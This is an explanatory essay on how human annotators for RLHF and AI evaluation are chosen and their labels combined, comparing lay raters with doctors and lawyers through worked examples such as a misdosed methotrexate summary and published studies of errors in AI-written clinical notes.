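# Choosing Annotators for AI Outputs by Professional Expertise and Lived Experience

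## How human judgments of AI outputs are collected and used

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. With only this training, it tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgments of what it writes. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the first model to write more of what the second scores highly. Developers also use human judgments to test models.

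The people who make these judgments are called annotators. An item is whatever an annotator labels, such as a summary, an answer, or a pair of answers. Some items require knowledge that most people lack. Matching means assigning items to annotators based on what each annotator knows.

RLHF for general-purpose assistants took its standard form in 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained it using the judgments of about 40 contractors. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to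 "human values" in any broader sense.

### What an annotator does

The InstructGPT contractors wrote example answers for the system to imitate. They also rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Finally, they ranked four to nine answers to the same request at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

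Comparisons matter most for training. Ratings are hard to combine across annotators because one person's 4 may be another's 3. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Annotators often compare two answers on a graded scale, from "the first is much better" through a tie to "the second is much better". Some early projects used eight-point scales, which have no midpoint and so force a choice, but recorded only which answer won.

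Lambert points out that a winning answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of the answers, including the winner, may be wrong.

A third kind of work uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric has ten criteria. Some are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and others are looser principles, such as using engaging language. Annotators may write the rubric, apply it, or both, though models now do much of the grading.

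Many professionals have joined this work to write rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who lost her content-marketing work to AI and then took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project invented questions that a chatbot user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours. On her next project, she judged real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to models. Companies still use crowdworkers, whom they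 recruit from a general online pool without testing them for specialized knowledge. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior) among the tasks the company gives them.

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. This means that models tend to repeat the same mistakes more than people do. The rule is fair for a varied pool of people judging things they understand, but it is much less reliable when they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

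### One comparison, from label to training

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps: annotators rank outputs, someone combines the rankings, a reward model learns from the combined rankings, and the reward model guides further training.

A hospital's discharge letter tells a patient with rheumatoid arthritis to take 15 mg of methotrexate once a week. Ten annotators see two language-model summaries of the letter. Summary X is clear and well organized but gives the dose as 15 mg once a day. Summary Y is clumsy but gives the correct dose. Taking methotrexate every day can kill a patient, but none of the annotators knows this or checks the dose against the letter. Seven choose X because it reads better, and three choose Y.

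The next step is aggregation, which combines several labels into one training signal. A majority vote would record "X is better" and drop the three dissenting labels. The developers could instead record the proportion who chose X, 70%. If only one annotator sees each pair, that person's choice becomes the training signal.

Then comes the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it produce a single number, a score, for any answer to any request. Developers link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If s(X) and s(Y) are the scores of the two summaries, the probability that an annotator prefers X is

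P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(X) − s(Y))))

Suppose X scores 1.2 and Y scores 0.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%.

In training, the developers know which answers the annotators chose but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With scores one point apart, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other.

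If the developers keep all ten labels and this pair is the only one that matters, the best gap between the scores is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, because at that gap the formula gives 70%. If they keep only the majority's verdict, there is no best gap, because the penalty keeps shrinking as X's lead grows. In practice, other comparisons limit the scores, and developers usually go through the data only once to keep the model from fitting it too closely. Even so, the majority vote records a divided opinion as a unanimous one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting scores depend on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the labels.

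A reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has seen. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 requests. Such a model learns which features tend to distinguish the preferred answers. From comparisons like this one, it would correctly learn that clear, well-organized summaries are good, but nothing about the dose.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the weight of that penalty determines how much a gap in scores matters. If training reached the exact optimum, it would multiply the odds of writing X rather than Y by exp(gap/weight). With the gap of 0.85 and an illustrative weight of 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 4,800, so a model that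 began equally likely to write either summary would write the one with the correct dose about once for every 4,800 times it wrote the other. Real training stops well short of the optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise warns that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the training that follows.

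### Measuring agreement

Because a mistaken label can have such far-reaching effects, developers want to check label quality. They usually do this by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how consistently annotators give the same label to the same item. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, only 22.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from two people choosing at random between two options.

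Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies to two annotators who sort the same items into categories, and it equals

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random but in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that the annotators disagree systematically. If chance agreement for InstructGPT was 50%, the 72.6% agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

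Correcting for chance lowers agreement scores most when one label is rare. If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 answers as harmful but have only four of those in common, they still agree on 88 of the 100, because most answers are plainly harmless. Chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.33. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in real data when it compared human and machine coding of texts from published studies. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, people agreed more than 85% of the time, but the chance-corrected figure stayed below 0.45.

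That figure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers like alpha because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

The intraclass correlation is used for numerical ratings. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains it as the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between annotators or random error. A value near 1 means that the rating depends almost entirely on the item, while a value near 0 means that it depends on the annotator or on chance. The measure is easy to misread because it can describe either a single annotator's rating or the average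 of several, which is more stable. If single ratings have an intraclass correlation of 0.40, the average of five annotators' ratings in the same data has one of about 0.77.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common convention for kappa, which treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds, and advises reporting the margin of uncertainty as well.

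None of these measures shows that a label is correct. If all ten annotators had chosen the smooth summary with the daily dose, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) notes that teams of annotators in education can be perfectly consistent while sharing a misconception. Low agreement can come from carelessness or vague instructions, but James observes that it may also reflect real ambiguity in the item or real differences in how people see it. Whether such disagreement counts as error depends on what the label is supposed to report.

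### Four items

The discharge summary is the first of four invented items that differ in the knowledge they call for.

- Item A is a summary of a hospital discharge letter with a wrong drug dose: methotrexate once a day instead of once a week.
- Item B is a summary of a court judgment. Two of three appeal judges rule against a tenant who sued a landlord, and the third writes a dissent, an opinion that explains why a judge disagrees with the outcome and that does not decide the case. The summary presents the dissent as the ruling, so the tenant appears to have won. Every sentence in it matches something in the judgment.
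- Item C is advice to a person with type 1 diabetes, who depends on insulin, and who wants to fast during Ramadan, taking no food or water from dawn to sunset. The assistant discusses insulin, the meal before dawn and when to break the fast.
- Item D is a pair of answers to a user who asks an assistant for its own view on abortion. One answer takes a side. The other declines to, and sets out the main positions instead.

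Ten crowdworkers could label all four outputs in an afternoon. A reward model would learn from every label in the same way, whether or not the worker had the expertise or experience to judge that output.

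## What a label is supposed to report

An annotator who marks an answer as harmful could mean that the company that built the assistant would not want it to give that answer, that the answer could injure someone who followed it, that most people in the annotator's country would find it harmful, or that the annotator thinks assistants should never write such things, whatever the company wants. Each of these is a different standard, and the right choice of annotator can depend on which one the label is supposed to report. A company's staff know best what the company wants, but they usually know less than a pharmacist about drug doses, and nobody chose them to speak for the public.

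Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: they extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority. Evidence can concern either a fact or a community's views, which makes four standards. Coyne argues that the choice of standard should shape whom developers recruit, what they ask, and how they check and combine the labels.

### The designers' wishes

On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, and they should answer as they think the designers would. Developers should therefore recruit people whose judgments resemble the designers', and ask questions such as "Which answer best fits company policy?" They can check the work against gold-standard labels, which are answers the designers wrote in advance, and drop annotators whose answers differ too much. Agreement between annotators is also a useful check, since they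 are all trying to give the answer the designers would. A majority vote is usually enough, because a label that differs from the rest is probably a mistake about what the designers want. The designers can also overrule any label they dislike.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 worked largely this way. Ouyang and colleagues first labeled some material for sensitive content and ranked some answers themselves, then measured how often candidates agreed with them. They also graded candidates' own replies to sensitive requests from 1 to 7. Their cutoffs, applied loosely, were 75% agreement on flagging sensitive content, 75% agreement on ranking, and a score of 6 for the written replies. After hiring, the researchers settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. They told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.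 This change is consistent with the extension model, because the designers wanted different things at the two stages.

The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired through the same suppliers without the test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. But extension requires annotators to match the researchers closely, and neither figure measures that.

OpenAI has since put its wishes into a public document, the Model Spec. According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, the company intended it partly as guidance for the people who label RLHF data. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* called it a "formal framework for model behavior". Annotators have to understand such a document to apply it, but they can apply it without agreeing with it.

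### Facts

When designers want evidence, an annotator's disagreement gives them a reason to doubt their own view. If the evidence concerns a fact, they should recruit people in a position to know it and ask something like "Given what you know, is this true?" Agreement is again a reasonable check, since there is one fact to find. Gold-standard labels help only if the people who wrote them knew the answer.

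Majority voting also makes sense here if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns people who judge independently and are each right with the same probability. Adding more people makes the majority more likely to be right if that probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below. With annotators who are right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven 92%. But only three of the ten annotators chose the summary with the correct methotrexate dose. If that 30% is typical of the pool, a majority of eleven would be right only 8% of the time, and hiring more annotators from the same pool would make the label worse.

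### A community's views

An outsider can also be wrong about whether people in a town find a joke offensive, but here the answer depends on what those people think. Developers can ask someone who knows the community well, or they can poll a representative sample, whose members need no special qualification. Coyne suggests questions such as "Would the community find this offensive?" Since a community may be divided, low agreement among annotators is not a sign of bad work, and their labels should not be judged against the designers' own. Developers should keep the proportion of annotators who gave each answer, because a majority vote would hide the division.

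Careless annotators are harder to catch under this standard. The usual method is to remove people whose labels differ from the majority's, but *ARTICLE* (2024) points out that this can silence minority perspectives and proposes checking whether each annotator is self-consistent instead. Some such check seems necessary, because people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review six decades of research on this tendency and test for it in two datasets of human ratings. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

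Self-consistency is also limited because it doesn't show that annotators are answering the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both would pass the check. Self-consistency doesn't test factual knowledge either. An annotator who doesn't know that daily methotrexate is dangerous could choose the wrong summary every time and still pass.

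### A decision

On the authority model, labels count because of who gave them. Evidence gives designers a reason to believe something. A decision gives them a reason to act even if they still disagree, much as a losing party has reason to accept a vote. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this standing. It takes a random or representative group, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", and designers who have consented to follow it. (Whether representative samples deserve this role is a large question in its own right.)

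The question should then make clear to annotators how developers will use their answers, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" Neither agreement among the annotators nor the designers' own labels can validate the result, because the group is setting the standard. How to combine the votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the default, and Coyne notes that it is easier to defend when the same people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another. If a minority would lose every time, giving its votes extra weight may be fairer.

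### Prescriptive and descriptive labeling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) made an earlier distinction that partly overlaps with this one. It separates prescriptive labeling, in which annotators apply a definition someone else wrote, from descriptive labeling, in which they give their own view of the item. A social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

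Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 in the control group. Asking people to apply criteria raised agreement only when the criteria were detailed. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets should be prescriptive, but that many, like the control group's task, rely on definitions loose enough for annotators' own views to influence the labels.

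Prescriptive labeling is close to Coyne's extension model. Descriptive labeling suits gathering evidence about a community's views, if the annotators represent that community. Röttger and colleagues say that representing a community takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, which few projects can afford. One project they cite gathered labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

Neither kind fits a question of fact very well. A doctor who checks a dose is neither applying the company's definition of a correct dose nor reporting a personal feeling about it. Coyne's scheme is the more useful of the two schemes for deciding when to call in a specialist.

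### The standards behind the four items

The hospital summary (item A) has a factual standard, so it makes no difference how many people prefer the smoother summary. Coyne cites medication dosage as a question on which designers have no special advantage over annotators, and recommends treating the labels as evidence.

Item B, the court judgment, also concerns a fact, in this case a legal one. Checking the summary sentence by sentence would not expose the error, so the annotator has to know which opinion decides a case.

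The advice on diabetes and Ramadan (item C) fits the scheme less neatly because it raises several kinds of question. How insulin acts during a long fast is a matter of fact. Whether the answer treats the fast in a way that observant Muslims would recognize and accept depends on a community's views. Neither doctors nor a poll can settle how much risk the person who asked should take in order to fast. Developers also have to decide which community they mean before polling anyone, because a representative sample of most countries would consist largely of people who have neither diabetes nor any experience of fasting.

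For item D, the two answers on abortion, annotators must judge whether the assistant should take a side. Doctors' and lawyers' knowledge of abortion doesn't settle that question. Reasonable people persistently disagree about such questions, and there is no independent standard for resolving them, so Coyne thinks extension and authority are both possible. The company could write a policy and have annotators apply it, which at least makes clear who is responsible. For political controversies Coyne favors authority, because decisions with such broad effects call for democratic input. This can hold even when the underlying question has a factual answer. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer.

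### Mixing the standards

Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" for a project whose parts work against each other. Suppose a company recruits a pharmacist to check medical summaries, but first tests all candidates on 20 summaries that the test's designers have labeled. Six contain dosing errors that the designers missed. The pharmacist catches all six and agrees with the designers on the other 14, so she scores 70% for agreement and falls below the 75% cutoff. A candidate who misses the same errors as the designers scores 100%. The test therefore screens out the independent knowledge that the company was recruiting for.

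InstructGPT's screening had a mild version of this problem. Besides testing agreement, Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. They wanted a team that could cover a broad range, but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic group. Coyne reads the question about sensitive speech as an attempt to gather evidence in a project based on extension. A candidate who recognized an insult that the researchers did not know would have lost points on the agreement test for the kind of knowledge that question was meant to find.

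Researchers still screen annotators this way. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset, one of the researchers labeled a set of texts, and candidates had to match more than 70% of those labels for both sentiment and emotion. This test makes sense if annotators are meant to apply the researchers' categories consistently, but if the dataset is meant to show how Arabic speakers read emotion in a text, the test removes some of the variation the dataset should record.

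*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) is a more ambiguous case. It uses native speakers of each language to judge whether texts are inappropriate in their values. In each batch of 50 texts, 10 come from an earlier screening that marked them as very likely inappropriate, and annotators pass if they call more than 95% of those 10 inappropriate. This check is defensible as long as the 10 are clear cases, since it then mainly catches inattention. When two native speakers reach judgments that a third cannot reconcile, the researchers discard the text and replace it, which is harder to defend. The community may be divided on those texts, and leaving them out would then make it look more united than it is.

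Outside pressure can also push a project into mixing standards. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), dataset makers report that peer reviewers may still ask for agreement scores, and treat low ones as a sign of poor data, even when the dataset is meant to capture disagreement.

Extension and evidence can go together. If designers only want the dose to be correct, extending their wishes means deferring to a pharmacist. Evidence and authority can also go together. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that we should accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Authority and extension cannot go together, because developers who select people for agreeing with them remove the independence that gave the group its authority.

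### Objections

Many labels mix fact and value, so assigning each a single standard may seem artificial. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An assistant could list the possible illnesses, send the user to a doctor, or offer reassurance. A physician can say which answer is most accurate, but medical training doesn't settle how to weigh accuracy against reassuring the user.

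To see how often such conflicts arise, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which of two answers better fit each of 21 principles for chatbots. In two safety datasets, the principles favored different answers for 15–20% of pairs. Even when there was no conflict, human annotators chose the answer that the principles didn't favor 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Some of those mismatches may be GPT-4o's errors rather than the annotators'. Either way, a preference label alone doesn't show the reason for the choice. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, recommends recording why one principle took priority over another.

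Coyne answers the objection by splitting the question into parts and giving each part its own standard. This helps, but an experiment by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, shows that the answers to the parts may not combine into the answer people give to the whole question. They wrote simple rules, such as a pet policy for an apartment building. Some crowdworkers said whether a picture showed any of the features that the rule prohibited, without seeing the rule. Others saw the rule and said whether the picture broke it. Since any one of the features was enough to break the rule, the two groups should have found violations equally often. But the first group's answers implied more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for pets and school meals. Models trained on those answers to predict violations lost about as much accuracy as if 20–40% label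 noise had been added.

Their explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging a violation. If that is right, developers who need a verdict have to ask someone for it rather than calculate it from factual answers alone.

A second objection is that "harmful" has no agreed standard. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked whether an answer was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Coyne would go further, with questions that have either a factual standard ("Could this dose injure the patient?") or a community one ("Would people here find this insulting?"). People would still disagree over which harms matter most, and that would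 again have to be settled by the designers' wishes or by a collective decision. If the designers decide, a written definition at least lets outsiders see their choice and object to it, which Röttger and colleagues count as a benefit of prescriptive labeling. No definition will cover every case, and *Hate Speech Criteria* observes that experts can differ even when they apply criminal law.

The hardest objection is that designers still choose the standard, so every label reflects their wishes. A partial answer is that they are not entirely free to choose, since no company policy can make daily methotrexate safe. Coyne also thinks companies can fairly decide some things, such as their assistant's tone, because the product and the reputation are theirs. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies and then submit to them, and a company could likewise set up a panel and not interfere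 with its results. This shows that a company can delegate authority, but it delegates very little if it can quietly replace the panel.

A company could also claim to follow the public while selecting annotators who agree with it, and so appear to share responsibility without doing so. To rule this out, outsiders need to know how the company chose, trained and checked its annotators. Even academic papers often omit some of this. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers frequently described how researchers had recruited annotators, but often left out how they had trained them and resolved disagreements, and how far the annotators had agreed. These gaps were especially common in studies that evaluated models.

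## What doctors and lawyers notice that other annotators miss

When a label is meant to record a fact, the annotator must be able to tell whether it is true, and for many facts almost anyone can. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by heart specialists who tried software that listens to clinic visits and drafts the notes, describes some of the software's mistakes in Dutch. It transcribed "pantoprazole", a stomach medicine, as "plantenzorg", which means plant care, and turned "nebivolol", a heart medicine, into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Any Dutch speaker would notice both mistakes. But the software also once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described a history of cancer. An annotator without medical training might miss that error, because the line is grammatical, sounds like something a doctor would say, and would be correct in some patients'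 notes.

In labeling, professional expertise means being able to detect errors that leave a text fluent and plausible, like the chemotherapy line. Language models are prone to such errors because their writing stays fluent when their facts are wrong. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other fields, warns that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can omit or invent enough to change a patient's treatment. Automated scoring can miss the problem too. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI-written notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward scored higher than physicians' notes on automated measures, but clinicians rated them lower.

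### Checking the hospital summary

In item A, the summary lists an arthritis patient's weekly 15 mg dose of methotrexate as daily. A crowdworker who sees only the summary can judge that it is clear and well organized. Given the discharge letter, the same crowdworker could find the words "once a week" and see that the summary is wrong, without any medical training. But a discharge letter may list a dozen drugs, and someone who doesn't know which details are dangerous has to check every detail equally closely.

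A pharmacist could catch the error without the letter, because doctors rarely prescribe more than 25 mg of methotrexate a week for arthritis, and 15 mg a day comes to 105 mg a week.

Omissions are harder to catch without professional training. Suppose the summary gives the right dose but leaves out the letter's warning to avoid trimethoprim, a common antibiotic that, taken with methotrexate, can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. A crowdworker comparing the two texts would see that a sentence is missing, but summaries leave out most sentences on purpose, and it takes training to know that this one has to stay. If the hospital doctor had left the warning out of the letter, comparing the texts wouldn't help, and only someone who already knew about the interaction could notice the gap.

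A pharmacist also can't catch some errors without the source. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared the records an AI system and a person made of the same simulated medication histories. The system got 46 of 2,160 details wrong. It recorded dutasteride with tamsulosin as solifenacin with tamsulosin, a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, and an allergy to prawns as no known allergies. Doctors prescribe both drug combinations to men with urinary symptoms, so a pharmacist who saw only the finished record would have no reason to object.

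### Checking the summary of the judgment

In item B, the summary reports a dissent as the ruling, so the tenant who lost appears to have won. Checking the summary against the judgment helps a lay reader much less here, because every sentence in the summary matches a passage in the judgment. The dissent may even be longer and better argued than the majority opinion.

A careful lay reader might look for the court's order, which usually shows whether the judges allowed or dismissed the appeal, but the reader would also need to work out who appealed. If the tenant had won in the lower court and the landlord appealed, "appeal allowed" would mean that the tenant lost.

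Lawyers also separate a court's holding, the reasoning it needed to reach its result, from remarks judges make in passing. In countries such as England and the United States, only holdings can bind later courts. If the majority had mentioned that a tenant who complained in writing might have won, a summary that presented this remark as the rule would be misleading, even if it quoted the remark accurately.

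Jurisdiction, meaning whose law applies, also causes trouble. The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom is the country's final court of appeal for most cases, but the New York Supreme Court is mainly a trial court, and two higher courts can overturn it. A summary that says "the Supreme Court ruled" could be accurate for either court but mislead most readers about the New York court's rank.

Legal advice can also mislead lay annotators. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put 18 questions about UK law to three lawyers and to GPT-4o. One question came from someone whose father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and described an offense of causing unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer who answered presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 is about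 breaking local traffic orders. A lay annotator might well count the matching name in GPT-4o's favor.

Another question came from a homeowner whose council had refused permission for a colored metal fence. GPT-4o cited two statutes and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer first explained that such a fence needs no permission if it meets certain height requirements, whatever its color or material. There are exceptions for places such as conservation areas, so GPT-4o's advice could still be right. But it never raised the most important question, whether the fence needed permission at all, and an annotator would need to know some planning law to notice the omission. Most readers would also miss that the order the lawyer cited applies only in England, although the homeowner asked about UK law.

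### Errors that doctors find in AI-written notes

In two recent projects, doctors looked for errors in AI-written medical notes. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes against consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their differences. The researchers work for a company that makes software for writing such notes.

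Part of this work was checking whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note. A careful lay reader could do much of that. The doctors found that 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) had no support. They then judged whether each error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which takes training, and decided that 84 could. These serious errors were most common in the note's treatment plan.

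The doctors needed their training even to identify omissions, because the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes and much had to be left out. They identified 1,712 omitted sentences as clinically relevant and judged that 286 of these omissions could have affected care.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own clinic visits. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error they rated 4 or 5.

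The invention rates in these two projects can't be compared directly, because Asgari and colleagues reported a share of sentences and the Davis project reported a share of notes. The notes in the Asgari study averaged about 29 sentences. If errors fell at random at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of those notes would contain at least one, which is three times the rate at Davis. Some of that gap may come from how the doctors checked. The Davis physicians mostly relied on memory, usually later the same day, and typically took 38 seconds to fill in the form. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. Comparing such figures requires knowing what the researchers counted and how carefully the annotators checked.

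The errors that Taylor and colleagues list also differ in what a person would need in order to notice them.

| Error in the AI draft | Severity (0–5) | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports electrocardiogram results as echocardiogram results | 2 | The recording, or enough training to see that the findings belong to a different test |
| Lists an anxiety drug that the patient's spouse takes as the patient's own | 2 | The recording, or being the patient or the spouse |
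| Adds "increase dose if symptoms improve", contrary to the plan | 3 | The recording, or knowing how doctors usually adjust a dose |
| Tells the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan | 4 | The recording, or being the doctor who made the plan |
| States wrongly that the patient has diabetes | 4 | The patient's medical record, or being the patient |

Unlike an outside annotator, the Davis physicians had been in the room. Another doctor reading only the draft would find nothing strange about aspirin for a sore ankle. A company that hires doctors to label such notes is paying for their medical knowledge, and still has to give them the recording or the medical record.

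### Lay people and doctors judging the same answers

Neither project asked lay people to check the same notes, so they show what doctors find but not what others would miss. For that, both groups have to judge the same outputs, and such comparisons can lead to three quite different findings:

- Lay annotators cannot tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.
- They prefer the less accurate answers.
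- They value something real, such as clarity, that professionals neglect.

If annotators can't tell two answers apart, their votes split about evenly and the reward model learns to score the answers alike. If they prefer the worse answer, the reward model learns to score it higher. If they are responding to clarity, their labels are good evidence about clarity, which a developer loses by discarding them.

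Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where physicians reply to the public. They had GPT-3 answer the same questions and asked four physicians whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). They used these ratings to choose 30 AI answers of high accuracy and 30 of low accuracy, then added 30 answers by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten of the 90 answers, one at a time, without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

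Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors'. Their trust ratings followed the same order, at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers, so on an even mix of high- and low-accuracy answers they would have been right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If three participants each had an independent 13% chance of rejecting a low-accuracy answer, a majority would reject it only about 5% of the time.

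This is fairly good evidence that lay readers struggle to tell accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones, but it probably overstates how many bad answers they accepted. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" went into the low-accuracy group, so a participant who called it valid wasn't plainly wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When three of them also rated the HealthTap doctors' answers, again knowing the source, they rated the AI's answers significantly lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. Knowing the source may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups were different people, but distrust of AI may have lowered some of the accuracy ratings.

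In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. This result doesn't show how well they could judge whether the answers were correct, which doesn't require knowing who wrote them. Someone who could spot AI writing every time might still know nothing about medicine.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but physicians and lay people can still judge their answers differently. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and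 conveying the right degree of urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay participants rated all three models favorably, with little difference between them.

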